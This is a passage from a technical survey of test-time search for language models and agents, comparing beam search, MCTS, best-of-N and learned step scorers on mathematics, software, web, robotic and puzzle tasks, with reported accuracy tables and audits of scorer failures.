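Token budgets can also end a search before it has produced good solutions. In *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026), a version of MCTS adjusts its search to the tokens that remain. The paper compared it with beam search on the hardest MATH problems, using Qwen2.5-7B:

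| Token budget | Beam search | Budget-guided MCTS |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 32.8% | 66.2% |
| 20,000 | 53.7% | 69.9% |
| 30,000 | 59.7% | 71.1% |

The beam search kept five prefixes and generated ten continuations of each. If a step takes 60 tokens, each round uses 3,000 tokens, and the smallest budget allows only three rounds. This may explain much of the gap at 10,000 tokens. When the budget tripled, beam search gained 27 points and MCTS gained five. The beam search figures also come from a single run.

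*Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) likewise finds that MCTS used fewer tokens than beam search, with slightly higher accuracy. The saving grew when both methods could stop as soon as they found a solution with a high enough score. MCTS completes solutions one after another and may find a good one early, whereas beam search extends all its prefixes together. However, stopping early makes the result depend more on the scorer, because one overrated solution can end the search.

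### How much room the generator leaves

Search can help more when the generator rarely succeeds alone. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, at least one of eight independent solutions is correct only 15% of the time, so even a perfect choice among them usually fails. If it succeeds 60% of the time, at least one of the eight is correct 99.9% of the time. Step selection can then barely raise the chance of generating a correct solution and can only help with choosing the answer.

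This matches Snell and colleagues' breakdown of results by difficulty, and may partly explain why Cinquin and colleagues found no benefit with a specialised mathematics model. It also fits Dalal and colleagues' results, where the weakest of three models gained the most from PRM-guided search.

In one of the more favourable results, *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B with PRM-guided search was about as accurate as Qwen2.5-32B on three mathematics datasets. This result makes search attractive to someone who can run only a small model, but it does not show that search would raise the larger model's accuracy by a similar amount.

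### Models that already reason at length

Reasoning models can often correct their own mistakes, so a search that discards a prefix because of one incorrect step may lose a solution the model would have reached.

Steps are also harder to define for these models. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) observes that they tend to outline the entire argument in an unstructured way, which makes step-level search difficult to apply. Its search method, using older models without this kind of training, substantially outperformed the reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B on a commonsense task, so search can still compete with built-in reasoning on some tasks. The result doesn't show that combining the two would help.

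*HyPER* (2026) tested the combination on AIME 2024, using Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and comparable compute for every method. A majority vote among independent solutions scored 83.3%. REBASE, a tree search, scored 80.0% with eight branches and 83.3% with 16. A PRM-guided tree search and a variant of MCTS both scored 73.3%.

The paper suggests that an external search tree disrupts the coherent chains of thought that these models learned to produce. The evidence is limited, because the difference between 83.3% and 73.3% is three problems out of 30, but none of the searches beat a simple vote.

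A larger study also found no benefit from beam search, but it used a weaker score, the probability of the text. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight models on AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. For the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply with beam sizes above two. For GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, it stayed flat or declined. These results are evidence against using text probability to choose prefixes, as Dalal and colleagues' perplexity results were for smaller models. They don't show how well the same models would perform with a scorer trained to predict success.

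*Value-Guided Search* provides that test for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The figures are averages over four competition sets:

| Generator and budget | Value-guided search | Weighted vote | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 256 solutions | 45.7% | 43.2% | 39.7% |
| 7 billion, 128 solutions | 56.4% | – | 50.5% |
| 14 billion, 64 solutions | 61.0% | – | 59.6% |

For the smallest model, search was six points more accurate than a majority vote. Weighting the vote by score, which requires no step selection, accounted for 3.5 of those points, and search added the other 2.5. The standard deviations of the two results are 1.0 and 1.4 points. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the combined gain was only 1.4 points.

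This decline may not mean that stronger models benefit less from search, because the budget also fell as the model grew, and the scorer was trained only on completions by the smallest model. The paper suggests that the largest model's solutions were becoming too different from the scorer's training data, and recommends training new scorers on more capable models.

The search also chose much less often than step selection usually does. It compared blocks of 4,096 tokens, each several pages of reasoning, so an average response of about 11,200 tokens involved only about three choices. In tests of block sizes from 16 to 16,384 tokens, accuracy fell when blocks were smaller than 4,096. Longer blocks give the model time to correct a mistake before the scorer judges it, and fewer choices give the search fewer chances to exploit scoring errors.

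In a control experiment, picking blocks at random but keeping the same weighted vote at the end gave lower accuracy. The final vote also mattered, because search brought no comparable benefit when the system returned the highest-scoring finished solution instead.

Some of the gain may come from more responses reaching an answer within the length limit. Up to half of the smallest model's unguided responses hit that limit first. The scorer's training treated unfinished responses as failures, and the search produced responses that were 12% shorter on average. A search can therefore improve accuracy by avoiding long detours, even if it is no better at selecting correct mathematics.

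Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning*, also found that intervening occasionally helped. Their system, Gambit, runs a fixed number of solutions in parallel. At regular intervals, it stops the lowest-scoring ones and starts new branches from the highest-scoring ones. A small scorer reads the model's internal activations after each paragraph, and Gambit ranks solutions by their average score so far. It branches only from solutions that have reached a minimum length, because early scores are unreliable.

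On one difficult AIME problem, 6.2% of 64 independent solutions were correct. When Yang and colleagues paused the solutions midway and continued 64 times from the highest-scoring one, 87.5% of the continuations were correct. They chose this problem as an illustration, and warn that committing to one partial solution can also produce confident wrong answers. Gambit therefore keeps many solutions running and picks the final answer by weighted vote.

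The method improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points on one competition and 3.3 on another, compared with methods that stop weak solutions without replacing them. On tests of 30 problems, these gains amount to only two problems and one problem. It also used up to 68.5% fewer tokens than independent sampling, a substantial saving.

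## Audits of step scorers: what they miss and which good paths they discard

Final accuracy doesn't show why a search failed. The generator may never have produced a good step, or the scorer may have ranked a good step too low for the search to keep it. To distinguish these cases, an audit has to check what the search discarded at each selection.

### Sorting failed searches by cause

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, ran this check on beam search with GSM8K and MATH. Two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, generated the solutions, and a value model scored the prefixes. At each step, the search kept eight of 64 candidates.

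Yu and colleagues completed each candidate four times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and counted it as viable if any completion reached the right answer. They classified a failed search as a generation failure if at some step none of the 64 candidates was viable, and as a selection failure if viable candidates existed but the search kept none of them.

Selection accounted for 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and the problems. (The definitions overlap, because a search that drops its last viable prefix usually has no viable candidates afterwards. The shares add up to 100%, so presumably the earliest failure decided.)

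The viability test can count nearly hopeless candidates as viable. The audit of one selection on MATH uses 1,024 completions, 16 for each of 64 candidates. If every candidate had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the right answer by luck, at least one completion would still succeed 64% of the time, and the audit would count it as a scorer error to drop a path that was hardly worth keeping. The test can also miss viable candidates. A candidate with a 2% chance of success fails all 16 completions 72% of the time. The audit is therefore good evidence that the search usually had something viable to keep, but a better scorer wouldn't necessarily have solved 80% of the failed problems.

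Selection failed most often when few candidates were viable. The search also depends most on its scorer in these cases, because random selection would usually discard the viable candidates. If only one candidate in 64 is viable, keeping eight at random retains it one time in eight.

Yu and colleagues gave the scorer up to 256 candidates for the first step. As the pool grew, more problems had a viable candidate, but the scorer's success at keeping one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. Keeping up to 16 prefixes narrowed but did not close the gap to a perfect selector.

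### When search falls behind repeated sampling

These losses add up over a whole search. Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling, which generates the same number of complete solutions independently. The table shows how many percentage points of coverage beam search gained or lost with DeepSeekMath. In the last column, neither the generator nor the scorer had trained on Level 5 problems, the hardest in MATH.

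| Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |

The search also used more computation, because it generated eight candidates per step for every finished solution. Generating 32 solutions this way took about as much computation as generating 256 independent ones, so with equal computation the search would have fallen even further behind. Its gain at one solution is also less impressive than it looks, because the search greedily selected among eight candidates at each step and was compared with a single unselected attempt.

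When the search used a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels, it was 37.8 points behind at Level 5 with 32 solutions. Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy and missing labels in that dataset contributed to the gap.

Coverage favours repeated sampling in two ways. It tends to be higher when solutions are diverse, and independent solutions are more diverse than the survivors of a beam, which often share most of their steps and so tend to be right or wrong together. It also counts one correct solution among 32 as a success, as if the correct one could always be identified. That is reasonable for theorem proving, where a program can check every proof. But someone who needs a single answer to a mathematics problem may not be able to tell which of the 32 is right, so a search with lower coverage could still give better answers.

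Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, measured accuracy instead and found a similar reversal with one type of scorer. They ran beam search with Llama-3.1-8B on 500 MATH problems:

| Scorer | 4 candidates | 8 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on step correctness | 43.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 23.0% |
| Value model | 42.8% | 45.0% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Prefix utility model | 57.4% | 60.0% | 68.0% | 73.6% |

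In a separate study, Park and colleagues measured 46.6% accuracy for single unaided solutions by the same model. The prompts may have differed, but the widest search with the correctness PRM was probably about half as accurate as no search. With Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy fell much less, from 72.8% at 20 candidates to 69.2% at 100.

Zhou and colleagues trained their own scorer, the prefix utility model, on how much a prefix raises the success rates of several small models compared with starting from scratch. Subtracting the same starting rate from every candidate doesn't change their order, so the prefix utility model's advantage over the value model probably comes from averaging over several models or from training on comparisons between pairs of prefixes.

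The correctness PRM learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its training target. Still, in all four tests (two generators, each on two problem sets), that PRM was less accurate with 100 candidates than with 20, while the prefix utility model improved. The value model improved in two tests and fell by 1 to 2 points in the other two. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* also found that results with a PRM trained on automatic step labels varied more with the number of candidates per prefix.

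### Relying less on the ranking

Yu and colleagues tried two simple changes to the selections they had audited. One was to draw the surviving prefixes at random, favoring those with higher scores. Each candidate is weighted by exp(score/temperature), so a higher temperature makes the draw more even. At a temperature of 10, the search kept a viable prefix 6.1 percentage points more often on MATH and 11.2 points more often on Level 5 problems absent from training.

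If scores lie between 0 and 1, as probabilities do, the highest-scoring candidate's weight at this temperature is at most 1.1 times the lowest-scoring candidate's. An almost random draw therefore did better than taking the scorer's top eight.

A search can discard good paths even when the scorer ranks candidates correctly. Suppose 64 candidates use four different approaches. The highest-scoring approach is viable 50% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time, independently. If the top eight candidates all use the highest-scoring approach, the search keeps a viable prefix 50% of the time. Spreading the eight over all four approaches raises that to 83%.

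The other change was to complete each candidate once and apply the same value model to the finished solution. Using only this score gained 1.7 points on MATH and 2.5 on the unfamiliar Level 5 problems. An equal mix of the old and new scores lost 0.8 points on MATH. The gains may be small because the value model still makes mistakes on finished solutions, and the method doesn't check the answer.

Both tests measured single selections, so they don't show how many more problems a full search would solve. Random draws in particular may discard a good prefix at a later step.

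### Why a useful detour looks like an error

Some scoring mistakes are hard to avoid because the evidence comes later in the solution. For example, an old method for solving *x* + *x*/7 = 19 starts with a convenient wrong guess, *x* = 7, which gives 8 instead of 19. Multiplying the guess by 19/8 then gives the right answer, 16.625. If the scorer's input ends at "*x* = 7", the step looks like a plain error, because only the next line shows that the solution doesn't rely on the guess being true.

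Detours like this are common in models that reason at length and revise their own work. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a PRM on the assumption that a solution is correct only if every step is correct, and acknowledges that this assumption fails when a later step can repair an earlier one.

Labels based on completions give a high score to a guess that later steps correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* treats this as a labelling fault. It uses a language model to find successful completions that explicitly correct an earlier step, and counts them as failures for that step. A search using these revised labels could abandon a path that would have corrected its mistake and reached the right answer.

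*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the scorer the later steps, along with its own verdicts on earlier steps. The scorer writes an analysis of the current step, then labels it correct or incorrect. Without the later steps, it located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases, chose the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. Adding the later steps reduced the share of cases in which it chose the wrong step to 15.7%.

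Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to no longer counting detours as errors. Later steps can also expose a real error, for example by leading to a negative length, so detours may not explain all of the improvement.

During a search, the later steps don't exist yet. The generator therefore has to finish the whole solution from each candidate before GPRM can score the current step. Zhang and colleagues compared the same 4-billion-parameter scorer with and without this information. The search results are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with solutions by Qwen2.5-7B:

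| Use of the scorer | Without later steps | With later steps | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in given solutions (benchmark score) | 61.6 | 72.6 | 9.6% |
| Best-of-8 (accuracy) | 47.8% | 50.0% | 15.9% |
| Greedy selection among eight candidates (accuracy) | 48.6% | 55.0% | 71.7% |

Letting the scorer see later steps improved greedy selection almost three times as much as best-of-8. This is plausible because best-of-8 compares complete solutions, so by the last step even the limited scorer has the whole solution in its input. When the scorer could not see later steps, greedy selection was about as accurate as a majority vote among eight solutions, which scored 48.0%.

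However, the control may have lacked earlier verdicts as well as later steps. It scored 61.6 for finding errors, which is also the average for a version in another test that lacked both (66.2 and 57.0 on the two benchmarks). Removing only the later steps gave 71.6 and 56.3, an average of 64.0. If the search experiments used the same control, some of the 6.4-point gain came from the earlier verdicts.

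The gain is also uneven. About two thirds of greedy selection's advantage over a majority vote came from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where accuracy rose from 57.5% to 85.0%. On MATH, the two methods were nearly equal, at 80.0% and 79.6%.

The generator's work grows by much more than the 71.7% increase in total tokens. For a ten-step solution, ordinary greedy selection with eight candidates generates 80 steps. Completing every candidate raises this to 8 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 440. The total rises much less because the scorer uses most of the tokens, over 17,000 to judge one solution.

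GPRM is thus a form of lookahead to the end of the task, in which the scorer uses both the text and the result of the simulation. As with any lookahead based on one simulation, an unrelated later mistake can make a good step look bad.

### Judging the steps of agents

An agent's step can be harder to judge than a line of mathematics because its value depends on what the environment returns and how the agent uses it. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 trajectories by five models on tasks such as web research, tool use and customer service. Two human experts per trajectory labelled each of the 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful, and they agreed on 89.1% of steps. After an error, every step that depended on it also counted as harmful until the agent corrected the error.

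Fan and colleagues then had 20 language models label the same steps. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking enabled, matched 81.6% of the human labels. But it correctly located the first error, or correctly found none, in only 65.8% of trajectories.

The benchmark's statistics imply that a judge could match about 63% of the labels by calling every step helpful, which makes the 81.6% less impressive. Eight of the 20 models did worse than that baseline.

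Both judges that Fan and colleagues examined in detail rated too many steps as helpful. They did worst on neutral steps, such as a search query that might or might not produce something useful. As with mathematical detours, the value of such a step often becomes clear only later, but here the judges usually erred by rating the step too highly. On the longest quarter of trajectories, the models' accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 points.

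The models had the complete trajectory, although the prompt instructed them to judge each step by the information available at the time. A step scorer guiding a live agent has only the history. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) is closer to this situation because it provides the history and two possible next actions, and tests whether the scorer picks the correct one.

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on agents that operate ordinary computer programs, using 278 tasks chosen because screenshots left the outcome unclear. About 500 of the 5,634 steps were wrong. The best judge found 43.0% of these, and slightly fewer than half of the steps it flagged were wrong.

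Judges of whole trajectories have a similar weakness. According to *OSReward* (2026), their main failure is accepting incomplete tasks as successes, because they rely more on the agent's written history than on what is on the screen.

Overrating does most damage when it puts a harmful action first, because an agent can't take back an email it has sent.

Imperfect step labels can still help to choose among finished trajectories. Fan and colleagues tested this on GAIA with eight trajectories per question. Picking a trajectory that DeepSeek-V3.2, with thinking enabled, predicted to be successful gave 56.6% accuracy. Using the model's step labels to choose among the predicted successes raised accuracy to 64.2%. Coverage was 77.4%. These figures all fit a test of 53 questions, so the improvement amounts to about four questions.

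The share of correct steps can be misleading on its own. Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks of the five agents but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on difficult tasks, before making more mistakes.

### Overconfident estimates of success

Scores can also cause errors when a system treats them as probabilities. Park and colleagues measured how far a widely used PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, overestimates success. They completed each prefix eight times and compared the success rate with the PRM's score. For solutions by Qwen2.5-7B, the average gap was 10 percentage points on MATH and 35 on AIME. For R1-Qwen-7B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the gaps were 11 and 51 points.

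Some of this gap arises because the PRM measures whether a step is correct rather than how likely the solution is to succeed. A correct first step on a very hard problem deserves a high score, even if the model will probably fail later. The chance of success also depends on which model continues the solution, and the PRM's input doesn't identify that model.

Even overestimates that preserve the ranking matter when a system uses the score to decide whether to stop, backtrack or generate more solutions. Park and colleagues studied the last of these decisions. If each solution succeeds with probability *p*, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

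*n* = log(0.01) / log(1 − *p*),

rounded up. This gives 7 solutions for *p* = 0.5 and 44 for *p* = 0.1.

The formula used the PRM's score for each question, taken before the model had written anything, to set how many solutions to generate, up to 64. With the raw scores, the system generated only about one solution per MATH question, so the PRM must have estimated the chance of success at 99% or more almost every time. An empty solution contains no mistakes, which may be why its score was so high. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy was 22.8%, compared with 47.6% when it always generated 64 solutions.

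Park and colleagues then fine-tuned the PRM on measured success rates to give a cautious estimate, one that the true rate should exceed about 90% of the time. With these estimates, the same model reached 46.2% using 64% of the full budget. Qwen2.5-7B reached 83.7% using 23% of the budget; with 64 solutions it reached 85.4%. Simpler corrections that rescale all scores in the same way worked less well on AIME, because an easy problem and a hard one with the same raw score still get the same corrected score.

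The calibrated estimates can also set the number of continuations per prefix in beam search. For the four ordinary models, this saved computation on MATH with little change in accuracy. But R1-Llama-8B, another model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, improved from 70.2% to 85.4% with 40% of the full budget. This may be because the smaller pools contained fewer overrated candidates for the search to select.

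## Trials with agents in software, web and physical tasks

An agent's step can change a file, a shopping basket or the position of a robot arm, and undoing that change may be slow or impossible. Trying a branch also takes time, because the system must run the program or load the page to learn what happens.

These limits determine which search methods an agent can use:

| Environment | Return to the middle of a trajectory | Start again from the beginning | Methods that work |
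|---|---|---|---|
| Written mathematics, or a simulator that can copy its state | Yes | Yes | All |
| Software container | Not reliably | Yes | Greedy selection, best-of-N |
| Live website or physical robot | Only by undoing each action | Often not | Greedy selection |

Lookahead is also possible in the last two cases if the system can predict what its actions will do.

### Software agents that can restart but not go back

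In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that fixes reported bugs in software projects. It works inside a Docker container, a self-contained environment where it can edit files and run commands. Tools for saving a running container may not preserve shared memory or the links between background processes. Repeating the commands in a new container is slow if they include compiling or testing, and the result may differ because of timing. These problems rule out MCTS, which has to return to earlier states.

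One method that still works is what the paper calls "1-step lookahead". At each step, the agent proposes four actions, a second model called a critic estimates how likely each is to lead to a working fix, and the agent executes the one with the highest estimate. Despite the method's name, the critic makes these estimates from each action's text and the history so far, without running or simulating any of the actions. This is greedy step selection with a learned value. The critic was trained on 80,000 successful and failed trajectories to predict eventual success, not whether an action looks sensible.

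The other method is a form of best-of-N. The agent attempts the whole task several times, each time in a new container, and the system keeps the attempt whose final action has the highest critic score.

The table shows the share of 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, that each method solved:

| Method | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided agent | 22.8% | 22.0% |
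| Step selection, four candidates | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Best of 5 trajectories | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Best of 10 trajectories | 37.6% | – |
| Step selection and best of 5 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Step selection and best of 10 | 44.1% | – |

In these runs, an agent that ended with an error instead of submitting a fix could start again up to ten times. These restarts alone raised the unaided Qwen agent's score from 16.2% to 22.8%.

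For Qwen, choosing among four actions at each step worked as well as choosing among five whole trajectories, and it probably used less compute. Most of an agent's compute goes to processing its long history, which four candidate actions share but five trajectories must each process separately. This comparison leaves out the critic, which also has to process the history at every step. For GPT-4o, choosing among whole trajectories did better, but only by two or three problems, and the critic had never trained on GPT-4o's trajectories.

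Step selection and best-of-N work well together because step selection makes each trajectory more likely to succeed, and best-of-N needs only one success among several. However, step selection adds less as the number of trajectories grows. It added 9.6 percentage points to a single Qwen run, 7.7 to the best of five and 6.5 to the best of ten. Zainullina and colleagues suggest that both methods might find the same solutions with enough computation.

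Using eight candidates per step and 15 trajectories, the Qwen agent solved 40.8% of the problems in the full benchmark. This was the best result at the time for a model with publicly available weights.

### How far ahead the critic looks

The same study tested myopia directly by changing the critic's discount factor, γ. A success *n* steps away counts as γⁿ in the critic's training data, so a low γ favours trajectories that finish quickly.

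For example, suppose an agent can submit its fix now with a 40% chance of success, or test and revise it over ten more steps and raise the chance to 80%. With γ = 0.9, testing first scores 0.8 × 0.9^10 = 0.28, so the critic ranks submitting immediately higher. With γ = 0.99, testing first scores 0.72, so the critic ranks it higher.

The success rate rose and the trajectories became longer as γ approached 1. Zainullina and colleagues read the trajectories and found that a longer horizon kept the agent from skipping important steps such as reproducing the bug or running tests. Because the agent and the selection rule stayed the same, this is unusually clear evidence that a short-sighted score hurts performance in a realistic task.

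The study also found signs of over-optimisation. The success rate rose with the number of candidates per step up to eight, then levelled off. Step selection also raised the critic's average scores for trajectories that failed, so some of the increase in scores did not reflect better trajectories. Zainullina and colleagues expect that a critic retrained on these misleading trajectories could make use of more than eight candidates.

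### Websites, where some actions are final

A failed attempt in a container has no lasting effects. But *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent can't make eight attempts to book a flight and keep the best one, because it can't refund the other tickets, so it has to choose before it acts.

A web agent can usually go back a page, so most of the risk comes from a few actions it can't undo, such as paying or sending a message. Greedy selection prevents mistakes in these actions only if the scorer can recognise them from the proposed action alone.

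Kim and colleagues trained a scorer on 40,000 comparisons between a human expert's action and an alternative. The scorer first turns the user's instruction into a checklist of subgoals, then judges how far each candidate action advances every item. The score therefore measures progress through a plan. This is less short-sighted than judging an action alone, but it doesn't estimate the chance of success.

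They tested it on WebArena-lite, a set of 165 tasks on realistic websites, with five candidates per step:

| Scorer | GPT-4o-mini as agent | GPT-4o as agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini without a checklist | 15.8% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checklist | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | 32.1% | 37.0% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 34.5% | 39.4% |

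When GPT-4o-mini both proposed and scored the actions, selecting actions by score lowered the success rate by a third. A model can evidently propose reasonable actions without being able to rank them. Adding a checklist removed this loss, but the same scorer still made the stronger GPT-4o perform worse.

In a separate test, the larger Web-Shepherd model had to pick the expert's action from five options. It was right at every step in 85% of WebArena trajectories, yet the best agent it guided completed only 39% of live tasks. The test was easier than live tasks because the expert's action was always among the options and the earlier actions were always the expert's. In a live task, the agent may propose five bad actions or reach a page an expert would never have visited.

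One of the scorer's most common errors was to undervalue steps that would help only later. For example, it sometimes gave a low score to scrolling down a page when the next screen would have shown the information the agent needed. It also misjudged what earlier actions had already done, which led the agent to repeat them, and it sometimes listed impossible subgoals, such as using a filter on a site that had none.

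### Step selection against best-of-N in simulated tasks

Kim and colleagues did not test whole-trajectory selection. Simulated environments allow this comparison because the agent can start again without consequences. Xi and colleagues made the comparison in WebShop, a simulated online shop, in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows written instructions, and on GSM8K. Their scorer predicts eventual success, and its training includes an extra term that penalises errors in how much the prediction changes from one step to the next.

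A beam of four prefixes with four continuations each is comparable to best-of-16, and a beam of eight by eight to best-of-64. These are the results with Qwen2.5-3B:

| Task | Best-of-16 | Beam, 4 × 4 | Best-of-64 | Beam, 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 69.0 | 72.5 | 74.0 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI | 91.4 | 89.6 | 94.4 | 89.8 |
| GSM8K | 72.4 | 70.5 | 74.7 | 73.4 |

Beam search was ahead on WebShop and behind on the other two. WebShop allows at most six rounds of interaction and BabyAI allows 20, which fits the idea that scoring errors do more damage on longer trajectories. But each agent test had only about 100 tasks, so chance could explain most of these gaps. Beam search has one advantage not shown in the table: if it scores actions before running them, it executes only the four prefixes it keeps at each step instead of all 16.

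The choice of scorer made a much larger difference. Xi and colleagues also tried an outcome reward model, which learns only to judge complete trajectories. When it guided Qwen2.5-0.5B on WebShop, success fell from 19.5% to 18.5% to 8.0% as the beam grew from two prefixes to four to eight. After training on expert examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 30.5% without any search. With the step-level scorer, success rose from 30.5% to 51.5% to 62.5% over the same beam sizes. The larger Qwen2.5-3B did not show this sharp drop with the outcome model, so scoring unfinished trajectories with such a model is risky but not always harmful.

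*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison across nine tasks, including household chores, text games and software tool use. Llama-3-8B scored 52.7 on average without search, 61.5 with best-of-5 and 63.3 with five-by-five beam search. Beam search considered 25 candidates per step, about five times as many as best-of-5, but did worse on four of the nine tasks. With equal compute, it might well have scored lower than best-of-5 overall.

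Whole-trajectory selection can also sharply lower scores on one kind of task while raising the average. Xia and colleagues trained their scorer only on Llama-3-8B's trajectories, but it improved the average results of several other models. With Qwen2.5-14B, best-of-5 selection raised the average over all nine tasks by 7.2 points but lowered the score on one group of tool tasks from 80.0 to 48.3.

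Xia and colleagues also tested whether the scorer needs the result of an action to judge it. Adding the result of the last action raised the average only from 61.5 to 62.0. However, they ran this test with best-of-5, where the scorer already has the results of all earlier actions. The gain could be larger for an agent that gets the results of its candidate steps before choosing one.

### Selection and training on household tasks

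Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, argues that beam search is impractical for agents in general, because the effects of their actions are uncertain and the system can't list future states in advance. Choudhury instead used greedy selection among 16 candidates per turn in ALFWorld, the simulated house. (The scorer is also called AgentPRM, but it is unrelated to Xi and colleagues' model.)

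The study alternated between training a scorer on the agent's trajectories and training the agent to earn higher scores. Both were Llama models with 3 billion parameters. The table gives success rates on 134 tasks:

| Agent | Without selection | With 16 candidates per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| After one round | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After two rounds | 85.8% | 88.8% |
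| After three rounds | 88.1% | 91.0% |

Selection helped every time, but apart from the second row it gained only about four tasks. Training the agent against the scorer gained much more, 23 points over three rounds, and afterwards the agent didn't need 16 candidates at every turn.

Choudhury tried up to 32 candidates. The first two agents kept improving, while the later ones gained little because they had fewer failures left to fix and because of over-optimisation. The over-optimisation was easiest to see during training. In one run, the success rate began to fall after 400 training steps, from 82% to 70%, while the scorer's ratings kept rising. Choudhury also trained several scorers on different parts of the data, hoping that disagreement between them would reveal the problem, but all their ratings rose.

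### Agents that keep searching

Information-seeking agents answer questions by searching the web, reading pages and running code. *PRInTS* (Lee, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) trained a scorer for these agents to estimate how much each step changes the chance of success, using labels from sampled completions.

With four candidates per step, average accuracy over three benchmarks rose from 29.5% to 38.8% for Qwen3-32B, and from 62.9% to 66.8% for Tongyi DeepResearch, a model built for this kind of task. A scorer trained on the same data to give only right-or-wrong verdicts raised Qwen's accuracy by 1.5 points. Selecting the step with the highest model confidence raised Qwen's accuracy by 3.3 points but lowered DeepResearch's to 55.0%.

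The scorer had trouble with long trajectories. When it was given the full history, Qwen averaged 39.5% on a subset of the questions, compared with about 36% without selection. When Lee and colleagues replaced the history with a short summary that the scorer updated after every step, the average rose to 47.2%. Search results and web pages fill the history with irrelevant text, which apparently made the scores noisier.

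Using more candidates helped at first. On the middle difficulty level of GAIA, the gain over the unaided agent was 2.5 points with two candidates, 3.8 with four and 8.9 with eight, but performance declined with 16. (The paper's text names Qwen as the agent here, but the figure's caption names DeepResearch, and the 3.8-point gain matches DeepResearch's other results.)

Lee and colleagues attribute the decline to the agent's failure to stop. A larger pool of candidates is likely to include at least one search that looks informative. The scorer ranks that search above a candidate that gives the correct final answer, and the same thing happens at the next step. The agent eventually reaches its step limit without submitting an answer it had already found.

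An exact score would not cause this, because no further search can do better than a correct final answer. But the scorer can only estimate whether an answer is correct, so checking one more source may always look slightly safer. Its input is the question, the summary, the latest tool result and the candidate step, which may not show how few steps are left. Each choice to continue can then look reasonable, even though the agent fails if it always continues.

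### Robots and other embodied agents

Robots use the same selection rule, but their steps are motor commands. In *DiVeR* (2026), a vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction and samples several "chunks", each a short sequence of commands. A verifier scores the chunks, and the robot executes the one with the highest score. With longer chunks, the robot makes fewer choices per task but commits to more movement before it can choose again.

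The verifier's training target is again important. *E-TTS* (2026) trains its verifier on comparisons between candidate actions, labelled by how far each one is from an expert's action in the same situation. This labels every step clearly without running the robot, but an action closer to the expert's is not always more likely to succeed. Suppose a robot has to reach past a cup, and the expert went around the left. Going around the right would also work, but it is further from the expert's path than going straight through the cup.

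Other systems try to score the consequences of actions. *ParallelWorld* (2026) describes two recent methods. One refines a robot's actions using their predicted outcomes. The other simulates candidate actions and ranks the simulations by how consistent they are with the action and with the geometry of the scene. This ranking should filter out impossible predictions, but a simulation in which the robot drops a plate can also be consistent, so the ranking needs a measure of whether the task succeeds as well.

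*Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) applies verification to embodied agents on two benchmarks, LangR and EB-ALFRED. Its method, VEGAS, trains the verifier on automatically generated examples of failed trajectories. VEGAS brought consistent gains, and the paper concludes that this training was essential for using additional computation well. This agrees with the web results, where an untrained scorer did more harm than good.

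### Training with an exact checker

In some tasks, a program can work out the best action from the rules. This is the most favourable case for step selection. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on three puzzles of this kind.

One puzzle was Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so pushing a box into a corner may make the puzzle unsolvable. The checker searches for the shortest solutions and approves every move that begins one. In Sudoku, it approves correct entries in the squares with the fewest remaining possibilities. In Minesweeper, it calculates the probability of a mine in each square and approves safe moves, or the least risky guess if no move is safe. An approved action scores 1, any other legal action 0, and an illegal action −1.

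At every step of training, the model proposes four actions, and the system executes one with the highest score. The model learns from all four. The training update credits each action only for its immediate score, but in Sokoban that score already reflects later moves because the checker has searched to the end of the puzzle.

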